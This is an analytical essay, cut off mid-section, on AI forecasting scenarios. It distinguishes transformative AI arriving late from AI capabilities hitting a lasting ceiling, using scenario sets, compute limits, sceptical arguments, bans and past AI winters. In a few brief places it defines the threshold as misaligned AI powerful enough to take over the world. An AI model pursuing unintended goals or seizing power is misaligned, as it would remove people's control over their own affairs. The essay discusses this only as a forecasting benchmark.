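# Late Arrival and a Lasting Capability Ceiling as Separate AI Scenarios

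## What separates AI that comes late from AI that never gets there?

Nobody knows how far or how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, so planners often write several contrasting scenarios and check their decisions against each. Many of these sets include a scenario called something like "slow", "stall" or "plateau", which can cover two quite different futures. In one, AI powerful enough to remake civilisation arrives, but only after several decades. In the other, AI stops improving somewhere below that level and stays there for as long as anyone could sensibly plan.

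A world where AI reaches a given capability level late may look the same for decades as one where AI never reaches it. We need to define a few terms to distinguish them, starting with that level.

### Where the threshold lies

Writers usually call that level transformative AI, but they disagree on how high it is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for AI that would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He sets the bar this high because people mostly want their projects to produce results before that point, and whatever they finish afterwards is likely to face heavy disruption.

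Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most people who encountered this definition thought it meant something much smaller, perhaps because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death or the two world wars.

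Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) set a lower bar for transformative AI in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes three levels. AI is "narrowly" transformative if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is simply "transformative" if it changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Only "radically" transformative AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. All three levels require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources.

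Whether AI "never" becomes transformative can depend on the standard used. If AI capabilities froze tomorrow, and firms, hospitals and schools spent the next twenty years building the frozen systems into everything they do, transformative AI might well have arrived by the electricity standard, but not by Ord's or Open Philanthropy's. Two people who disagree about whether AI will ever be transformative may therefore expect the same events and differ only over the standard. Ord's high standard is better than the electricity standard for comparing AI that comes late with AI that never gets there, because AI might meet the lower standard merely by spreading.

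Ord's definition mixes abilities with effects, since the power to take over is an ability and a doubled rate of progress is an effect. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion forum, draws the same distinction between "transformative AI", which refers to effects on the world, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which refers to abilities and means AI that can do all or nearly all the cognitive work that people do. It is cleaner to treat both parts of Ord's definition as abilities and ask whether the systems *could* double the rate of progress, even if no one has yet set them to work on it. On that reading, slow bureaucracy cannot prevent transformative AI from arriving, though it can keep people from noticing that it has.

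The line is still fuzzy. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't name the step at which they entered the cloud, but the idea of being inside it is useful for planning a route from the valley. The idea becomes less useful as they get closer.

### What AI can do and how far people use it

Capability means what the best AI systems can do, and diffusion means how far those capabilities have spread through firms, governments and daily life. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from capability to diffusion into stages. New methods come first, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Next come products, such as a code editor with AI built in, then early adoption by individuals who make simple apps, and finally adaptation, as people rearrange what they do around the technology. A review on Jotwell,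 a legal scholarship site, gives a version for lawyers. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion begins when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

AI adoption can run ahead of capability or lag behind it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five stories about AI at the end of the decade and scores capability and adoption separately from 1 to 5. Two of the stories, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", both score 1 for capability, but adoption is 1 in "Slow Burn" and 3 in "Open Frontier". That difference is enough to change the outcome from little economic uplift to modest growth and considerable job losses. The Government Office for Science also allows that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access is scarce or if law, regulation and habit stand in the way.

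Late arrival and a lasting ceiling are both claims about AI's capability, so a sluggish economy is poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. Hospitals may make little use of AI because there are no good systems to buy, which is a fact about capability, or because their insurers will not cover the excellent systems that exist, which is not.

### Scenario sets and their horizons

The five British stories form a scenario set, a small group of contrasting stories about the future that planners use to test a policy rather than to predict events. Each story is a branch. A minister with a plan to retrain accountants, for example, can ask how the plan would fare in each branch and change it if it fails badly in one. The Government Office for Science treats estimating how likely each branch is as outside the scope of its set.

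A scenario set also has a horizon, the last year that it describes. The British set's horizon is 2030, but each branch is followed by a short "Outlook to 2040", with a warning that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, also stops at 2030. It has four branches, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and it too assigns no probabilities.

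### Stall, late arrival and lasting ceiling

A stall is an observed period of little progress in capabilities, whatever follows it. In Hobbs and colleagues' stalling branch, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though they are easier to use and adoption continues to spread. The British "Slow Burn" scenario describes a milder slowdown after 2028 and explicitly leaves the outlook to 2040 open. Developers in that scenario keep looking for new basic designs. If they find one, the effects could be much larger later, and institutions could be either better prepared or caught off guard.

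Late arrival means that transformative AI comes more than about twenty years after the scenario is written, which for a scenario from 2026 means after about 2046. This cut-off is a convention, and it needs stating because the everyday meaning of "late" has changed. Ord, citing the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "long timelines" meant no sign of AGI within thirty years, whereas many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty. A twenty-year cut-off puts late arrival beyond most of those forecasts. Ord's own median date, 2038, is well before it. He reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which is also just before the cut-off.

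A lasting ceiling means that AI capabilities stay below the transformative level for longer than any plan could cover. This weak sense of "never" is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that AI will literally never reach that level.

The strong claim is that transformative AI is impossible in principle, whatever the machine's design and however much money and time go into it. Defending it requires an argument about what machines are. The weak claim is only that passing the threshold might be possible but cost too much, or depend on an idea that nobody has for two hundred years. Pension systems and power stations require plans that run for decades, but hardly any plan runs past a century, so a planner can treat AI that arrives in 2200 the same as AI that cannot exist. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone combine the two when they report that many people thought the radical level "hundreds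 or thousands of years away, or even impossible". These are different beliefs philosophically, but the difference doesn't matter for planning.

Aircraft are a familiar example of the weak sense. Hobbs and colleagues use them as the historical parallel to their stalling branch. The speed of passenger planes rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound and made faster passenger travel impractical. Faster flight was still possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for more than a quarter of a century, but the rest of the industry did not follow. Meanwhile, air travel kept spreading to people who had never flown, so the technology diffused even though typical speeds had stopped rising.

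### Three invented paths

Three made-up histories show how these terms fit together. All three begin in 2026 with the same systems.

On path A, capabilities keep improving and pass the transformative threshold in 2033. On path B, they stall in 2029, and the best systems hardly change for sixteen years. Progress resumes in 2045 and capabilities cross the threshold in 2055, so path B is a late arrival. On path C, capabilities stall in 2029 at the same level as on path B and stay there, so path C has a lasting ceiling.

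What a scenario set can show of these paths depends on the year in which it ends:

| Horizon of the set | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | improving, still below the threshold | one year into a stall | one year into a stall |
| 2040 | past the threshold since 2033 | eleven years into a stall | eleven years into a stall |
| 2050 | past the threshold | improving since 2045, still below the threshold | twenty-one years into a stall |
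| 2060 | past the threshold | past the threshold since 2055 | thirty-one years into a stall |

Paths B and C are identical until 2045, so a scenario set that ends in 2030 or 2040 cannot show the difference between them. A single branch called "stall" describes both paths accurately up to the set's end date. This causes problems only when a reader extends the branch past that date, for instance by treating the stall as permanent when planning something that must still work in 2055. For example, a child who starts school at five in 2035 would be twenty-five when path B crosses the threshold in 2055.

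The table has a second lesson, less comfortable for anyone who hopes simply to wait and see. In 2044 an observer on path B has fifteen years of flat results, exactly as an observer on path C does. Extending the horizon to 2060 separates these two paths but does not settle the general problem, because by then path C looks just like some path D on which progress resumes in 2070. Nobody ever observes a lasting ceiling. People observe a long stall, and "it will last" is a further claim, which has to rest on what is causing the stall. (A forecaster who cannot settle the cause can still divide the probability between late and never.)

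### How high the ceiling is

A capability ceiling has both a level and a duration. Path C specifies a date but no level, so it leaves out how capable AI could become, which people living under the ceiling would want to know.

One rough measure of how high a ceiling sits is the length of task that AI can finish on its own about half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR tracks this for software work. In the scenario from Hobbs and colleagues where progress stalls, AI levels off at coding tasks of about four hours. In their scenario where progress slows, it reaches about two days by 2030. Their paper came out in February 2026 but uses information only up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, puts the frontier in February 2026 at 12 hours, so any lasting ceiling for coding must now be above four hours. The measure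 covers one kind of work at partial reliability, so it does not show that AI could manage 12-hour jobs in general.

The ceiling can also differ from one ability to another. Hobbs and colleagues sketch one variant in which AI improves only at coding and mathematics, and others in which it learns to run simple errands on a computer or in which robots improve. They scored the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on each of nine abilities, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is roughly human. "The ceiling" is therefore shorthand for several limits, which AI need not reach at the same time. Progress also need not stop entirely for there to be a ceiling, since capabilities could keep rising slowly forever without reaching the threshold.

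Path C, in which AI hits a lasting ceiling, would look very different to an office worker depending on how high that ceiling is. If AI stopped for good at the level of the OECD's stalling branch, people would have a knowledgeable assistant that needs detailed prompts, sometimes makes things up and cannot properly learn on the job. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario set from a European think tank, has a similar branch named "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. If AI instead stopped at the level of the OECD branch where progress continues until 2030, it would handle many digital professional tasks that take a person a month, with little supervision inside limits that people set. These systems would still learn poorly after release and cope badly with messy real-world situations, and arguably they could neither seize power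 nor double the pace of science.

The vague threshold also causes the most trouble when the ceiling is high. Its exact position makes no difference if AI stops far below the transformative level. But if AI stops just below it, some people will insist that it is already transformative, like hikers in Ord's mist who insist that they are already in the cloud.

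## What could stop AI for good, and what could only delay it?

To judge whether the cause of a stall will last, it helps to ask whether a new method of building AI, more money, or a change of politics could remove it. If any of these could do so within some decades, the cause leads to late arrival. A lasting ceiling requires a cause that none of the three would remove, or one that people deliberately keep in place.

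| Possible cause | Would a new method remove it? | Would more money remove it? | Would a change of politics remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little power, chips or data | Yes, if it needs less of them | Yes, after years of building | In part, through permits and grid rules |
| Current methods fall short | Yes | Only by paying for research | No |
| No computer could ever do it | No | No | No |
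| The next step costs more than it earns | Yes, if it is cheaper | Yes, if someone accepts the loss | Yes, if a government pays |
| A law or treaty forbids it | No, but it could make cheating easier | No, but it could pay for cheating | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses | Not until people rebuild | Not until people rebuild | Not until people rebuild |

### Limits on power, chips and data

AI companies have improved their systems largely by using more computation for training, the stage at which a model learns from data. They measure this computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and examined what might end that growth. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, 10,000 times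 its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest training run this allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at many linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
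| Latency, the time signals take to pass through a model | hardware like that of 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to become a limit first, followed by chips. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Including cooling and other overheads, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of about 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a more efficient number format to double that gain, and companies to train for three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. US data centres used an average of about 20 gigawatts at the time, mostly for purposes other than AI, and the country generated an average of 477 gigawatts.

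Later estimates don't make the power limit much tighter. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* covers a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, which forecasts that one leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. It also reports that US capacity for AI could grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50. The 2024 study's central figure was about 30, but that was a deliberately cautious estimate of supply, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. One company could not use all of this capacity for training anyway. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's power.

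Construction time may matter more than total supply, though the delays it causes last years rather than decades. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI points out that xAI finished its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, but that Meta's Hyperion cluster, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. The 2024 study also estimated that a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them in three to five years.

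Slower scaling postpones progress without ending it. If computation quadruples every year, it grows 10,000-fold in under seven years. At 1.5 times a year, the same increase takes about 23 years. If companies could never get any more electricity and only chip efficiency improved, at the 1.28 times a year that Epoch AI measured between 2010 and 2024, it would take about 37 years. Nobody knows how much computation transformative AI requires, and better algorithms would shorten all these times. But a shortage of power could easily delay transformative AI from the 2030s to the 2050s or 2060s.

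A lasting ceiling from inputs requires a much stronger assumption, that the threshold takes more computation than any society could ever supply and that nobody will find a more efficient method. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text on the internet. The brain may be hard to match, since it took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, but it shows that human-level thinking doesn't require gigawatts of power or trillions of words.

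### Methods that may run out

Many critics think that more computation will not help because the approach itself is wrong. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. If they cannot learn something essential that way, extra computation would stop improving them before they reached the threshold.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that human-level ability requires a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict what its actions will do, and that language models have none. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, interprets LeCun as doubting only that a system can learn a world model from text. A network could in principle contain one, because mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any continuous function. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that intelligence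 requires reasoning about interventions and that language models cannot do it. Guerzhoy interprets this, too, as a claim about learning.

Neither LeCun nor Pearl expects machines to stay where they are. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a design that he thinks would work, and he has since left Meta to build such systems at his own company. Pearl wants machines to use the mathematics of cause and effect that he has worked on for decades. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, favours hybrids that join neural networks to explicit symbolic rules. All three expect current methods to reach a limit and other methods to go further. That amounts to late arrival only if the replacement takes more than about twenty years to find and develop.

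Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many sceptical arguments come down to what language models can learn from a feasible amount of data. Other arguments apply more broadly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human-level thinking requires working out which facts matter in any new situation, a problem that is intractable in general. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no ordinary computer can match a human mind. He appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But he also suggests that the mind may be a different sort of computation, in which case engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics.

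The sceptics' case for a ceiling therefore depends on nobody finding a replacement for centuries, even though far more researchers are looking than ever before. That could happen, but few of the critics predict it.

### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can in practice build human-like AI by machine learning. They grant that the mind may be a form of computation, and so that a thinking machine is possible in principle. But they claim that finding one is intractable, meaning the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

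The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone might ever invent.

1. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour that a person might show in it. Strings of zeros and ones represent both, and *n* is the length of the situation string.
2. Ingenia looks for a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a human-like way. For each situation, a set *Bₛ* of behaviours counts as human-like, out of a larger set *B* of all possible behaviours.
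3. The pass mark is very low. The program passes if Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*), which means that it picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would. Ingenia's method need not even succeed every time, only with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be tiny, so long as they do not shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.
4. Van Rooij and colleagues then bring in a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of a string *x* with a single digit *y*, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
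5. Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The solver could feed it the puzzle's samples as though they were human behaviour and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the answer would be "perfect", and otherwise "chance".
6. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since nobody can do that, the method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024) shows in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the weak point is in step 5. *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in step 1, but in step 5 it is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. The rules of chess, for instance, help to predict chess moves. The proof shows only that no efficient method learns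 every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, which computer scientists already knew.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "sorting the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled pictures. The mathematics still works, yet neural networks learned to sort ImageNet in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no method can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

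To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour and a reason why no learning method could have built-in tendencies that suit it, in the way that the structure of convolutional networks suits natural images. Guerzhoy says that human behaviour might still turn out to be intractable to learn.

The low pass mark is another reason for doubt. Today's chatbots constantly produce replies that a person might give to a question, and a random string of characters would almost never be one. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that rigorous tests show these systems to be "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. But the formula weights situations by how often they come up in *D*, so failures in situations that people almost never meet would barely count.

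Even a sound version of the argument would only partly support a lasting ceiling. Van Rooij and colleagues draw their conclusion about systems built in the next few decades, although an intractable problem would stay intractable after that. They also discuss human-like AI, but a machine might pass Ord's threshold without behaving like a person.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against modelling the mind

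Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and call AI that equals human intelligence impossible "for mathematical reasons". They certainly mean a ceiling, not a delay. According to a press release from Smith's employer, the University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), machines won't surpass us, "not by 2025, not ever!" Saba (2022), reviewing the book, thought its argument was perhaps the strongest ever made against strong AI.

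They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so giving a computer human intelligence would require a model that predicts how the human brain and nervous system behave. But the brain is a complex system in a technical sense. Its parts change their roles, energy constantly flows through it, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what a brain does.

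Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their argument mainly on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the long-run average for one individual equals the average across all possible individuals. They borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as they lose multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Over many rounds, almost everyone therefore ends up poor even though the average rises.

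Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are much less regular than this game. Machine learning is only guaranteed to work well on new data if those data come from the same distribution as the training data. The distribution of data from human life keeps changing, so they conclude that success in training doesn't guarantee success later.

That is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. Nobody could guarantee that a doctor who qualified in 2010 would cope with a new disease in 2020, but many did. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain responds adequately to situations it has never prepared for. They need a reason why no machine could do the same, and critics have published several different objections to the one they give.

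Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the job is impossible with current mathematics. They write that complex systems do not fit any "known type" of model, but they do not prove that no other type could exist. Rapaport, a computer scientist, also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. A self-driving car, for example, would be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. An AI does not have to think the way a brain does to produce the same results.

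Simon (2023), reviewing the book in a philosophy journal, asks what it means to cope with a complex world. People deal with hurricanes by using computer models that are only approximately right. If that counts as coping, approximate models are enough for AI as well. If it doesn't, people can't cope either, and AI need not do better to match them. He also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same kind. Forecasters may never predict the exact minute a given hurricane makes landfall, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, even if nobody could upload a particular person's mind to a computer, for the reasons Landgrebe and Smith give, somebody might still be able to build a new system with human-level intelligence.

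### The brain as a counterexample

Brains exist, and they are physical objects, so human-level intelligence is physically possible. That is the shortest reply to any impossibility argument.

Some physicists hold that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is unproven, and that a simulation would in any case require the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They also point out that an exact simulation of one brain would not predict the changing world around it. They do not claim that the mind is more than physical.

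This argument works well against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but poorly against the observation that natural selection produced brains without modelling them. In evolution, variations arose and the ones that worked survived, and machine learning does something loosely similar. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that computers can only run mathematics, while cells are not limited in this way. Even if they are right, the ceiling would apply to computers and not to every device engineers might build, such as one grown from living neurons.

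Guerzhoy's 2026 paper uses the same fact to argue against claims of intractability. These claims rest on unproven assumptions, chiefly that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. If it is intractable for any physical process to produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an event happened. The argument does not apply to the narrower claim that learning from records of human behaviour is intractable, because evolution did not learn from such records.

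The existence of the human brain makes the strong kind of "never", that matching it is impossible, very hard to defend. The weak kind, that matching it is possible but never happens, remains open and would have to result from expense, choice or disaster. The brain's existence also doesn't show that engineers will match it within two hundred years.

### Paying for the next step

Airliner speeds plateaued largely for economic reasons. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* identifies fuel as the main one, and notes that today's airliners cruise slightly slower than the Boeing 707 of the 1960s. Flying 10 per cent faster takes about 21 per cent more energy, according to Slate in 2011. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* describes Concorde, the exception, as unsustainable.

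Law also helped keep airliners from getting faster. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* blames premature, inefficient designs and the ban on supersonic flight over land, and promises a revival. Boom wants to sell supersonic airliners, so it has an interest in calling the plateau temporary. The plateau might yet end, but it has lasted some sixty years, long enough that an airport planner who assumed in 1965 that speeds had peaked would have planned well for an entire career.

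AI could stop in the same way if each improvement cost far more than the last and customers hardly noticed the difference. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts total capital spending by 2030 at up to $2.35 trillion in its fastest scenario. If revenue disappointed investors, spending at that rate would stop.

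A permanent stop is less likely for AI than it was for aircraft, for two reasons. First, the cost of a given computation keeps falling, whereas air resists a plane as much today as it did in 1960. If chip efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, a given training run will need a tenth of the electricity after about nine years, so a project that loses money in 2030 might be profitable in 2045. Second, a faster flight saves a passenger a few hours, but AI that could double the pace of science would be worth an enormous amount to any government or company. An economic stall could last if chips also stopped improving and no state chose to fund the work anyway, but otherwise it looks like a cause of delay.

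### Bans that people would have to keep up

Governments could stop AI on purpose. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A temporary pause like this would only delay AI. In the same month the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that six months was too little and that a moratorium on large training runs should be "indefinite and worldwide". He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and to lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

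The cap would have to fall over time because a fixed limit gets easier to evade. A forbidden training run that draws 6 gigawatts would be hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. If chips became 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, the same run would draw about 43 megawatts twenty years later, less than twice the power Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Better algorithms would reduce the power needed further. A treaty could slow this by restricting chip-making as well, but inspectors would then have to monitor a larger industry.

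Compliance is also hard to sustain. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but secretly violated it for years with a vast biological weapons programme. Countries would have to comply with an AI ban more fully and for much longer, because a single large defector could end the ceiling for everyone. Every new government in every capable country would have to keep the ban.

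An "indefinite" pause can be one with no fixed end date or one that never ends. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. If those conditions were met in 2060, the result would be late arrival, and if they were never met, it would be a lasting ceiling. Supporters of an open-ended pause argue that a fixed date makes little sense when nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve. Opponents argue that a pause would deny sick people treatments that AI might discover, that rivals would cheat, and that enforcement would require intrusive surveillance. They also worry that a prohibition might last longer than necessary, because the agency enforcing it would have little motive to declare the danger over.

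A ban is the most direct way to deliberately impose a ceiling. It also takes the most work to maintain, so a pause of ten or thirty years seems much easier to achieve than one of two hundred.

### Collapse

A nuclear war or an extraordinarily bad pandemic could destroy the economy that builds AI. Chip-making is especially fragile because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the world's advanced chips. A war over Taiwan could set AI back by years even if the rest of the economy carried on.

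Recovery from a wider collapse might take decades or many centuries. Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within roughly fifteen years of 1945, with their skills largely intact and help from abroad. By most estimates, though, no city in Europe matched ancient Rome's population of about a million until London did around 1800. A collapse on the Roman scale would delay AI beyond any planning horizon even if people eventually rebuilt, and human extinction would make the ceiling permanent. A plan for ordinary life under a ceiling would be useless in either case, because ordinary life would not continue.

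### What the AI winters show

AI research has been through two long slumps, known as AI winters. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they would match the range of the human mind in the "visible future". By the mid-1970s governments had lost patience with such promises. Britain cut its funding because of a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and American military funders cut theirs. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, and fell again after that market began to collapse in 1987.

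A limit on one method helped cause the long neglect of neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, simple networks with one layer of adjustable connections, could not learn certain elementary patterns. Networks with more layers could learn them. In 2012, once researchers had enough data and faster chips, such networks overtook other methods at recognising images, and the current boom followed.

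In both winters, AI was held back by a lack of money and adequate methods, and it recovered when it got new funding and new methods. This is decent evidence that a stall from either cause ends within a few decades, though two winters are a very small sample. It is little evidence about a stall caused by a treaty or a collapse, which AI has never experienced.

### How high a ceiling would now have to be

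AI is not in a winter now. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an undated Epoch AI page, lists the best score as 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) and 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1). Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model, OpenAI's newest flagship, a score of 167. That month, Epoch AI reported that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of flattening.

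The length of software task that AI can finish half the time, as measured by METR, has risen even more steeply. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure above 16 hours, so its chart can't show whether growth has slowed since then.

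Landgrebe and Smith distrust such scores, with some reason. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, as well as signs that leading models had seen some answers in training. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release, while comparable models scored more than 70 per cent on the older test. Some of that gap reflects harder tasks, and 23 per cent on unfamiliar professional software is still a meaningful score. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail tests with truly new material, but they concede that models have measurable, though more modest, success on tests that resist contamination.

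These trends rule out low ceilings. Sixteen hours is four times the level at which AI stops in Hobbs and colleagues' stalling branch. If the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, the rate that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 for a stricter version of METR's measure, it would grow from 16 hours to a full working month (about 167 hours) by around spring 2027. Anyone who expects AI to stop for good below month-long software tasks must therefore expect a stall to begin almost at once.

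A ceiling at a higher level of capability is easier to imagine, and the physical world might impose it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of science will advance less than the digital parts by the end of the decade. For example, any drug that regulators approve through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development. If experiments limit the pace of science more than thinking does, AI could exceed human researchers at every desk job and still not double the rate of discovery. But Epoch AI also expects strong incentives to overcome these bottlenecks, and AI might help by designing better laboratories and robots. If the bottlenecks are overcome, slow experiments would only delay transformative AI.

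## Why do published scenario sets put both in one branch?

Three recent scenario sets each have a branch in which AI progress slows or stops, and a reader could take that branch for the start of either a late arrival or a lasting ceiling. None of the sets sorts its stalls by cause, which largely decides whether a stall will end, or by what happens afterwards. The British set ends too early to show any difference between the two outcomes, the OECD set groups together causes that have different prospects, and the set from the think tank CFG records whether AI has reached a milestone but not when it might. These sets are examples, not a survey of the field.

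### A story that ends in 2030

In "Slow Burn", the Government Office for Science blames the slowdown after 2028 on a shortage of computing power, the limits of current designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. AI share prices fall in 2028, and by 2030 the leading developers put more effort into selling the models they have than into building better ones. The main story stops there, about two years into the slowdown. That is too early to show how the slowdown ends, so only the short "Outlook to 2040" can hint at what follows.

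That outlook has two endings. In one, a new kind of model ends the slowdown and takes institutions by surprise, possibly with China in the lead. In the other, AI's economic effect stays modest, much like that of computers and telecommunications in the 1990s. A quick reader would probably take these for late arrival and a lasting ceiling.

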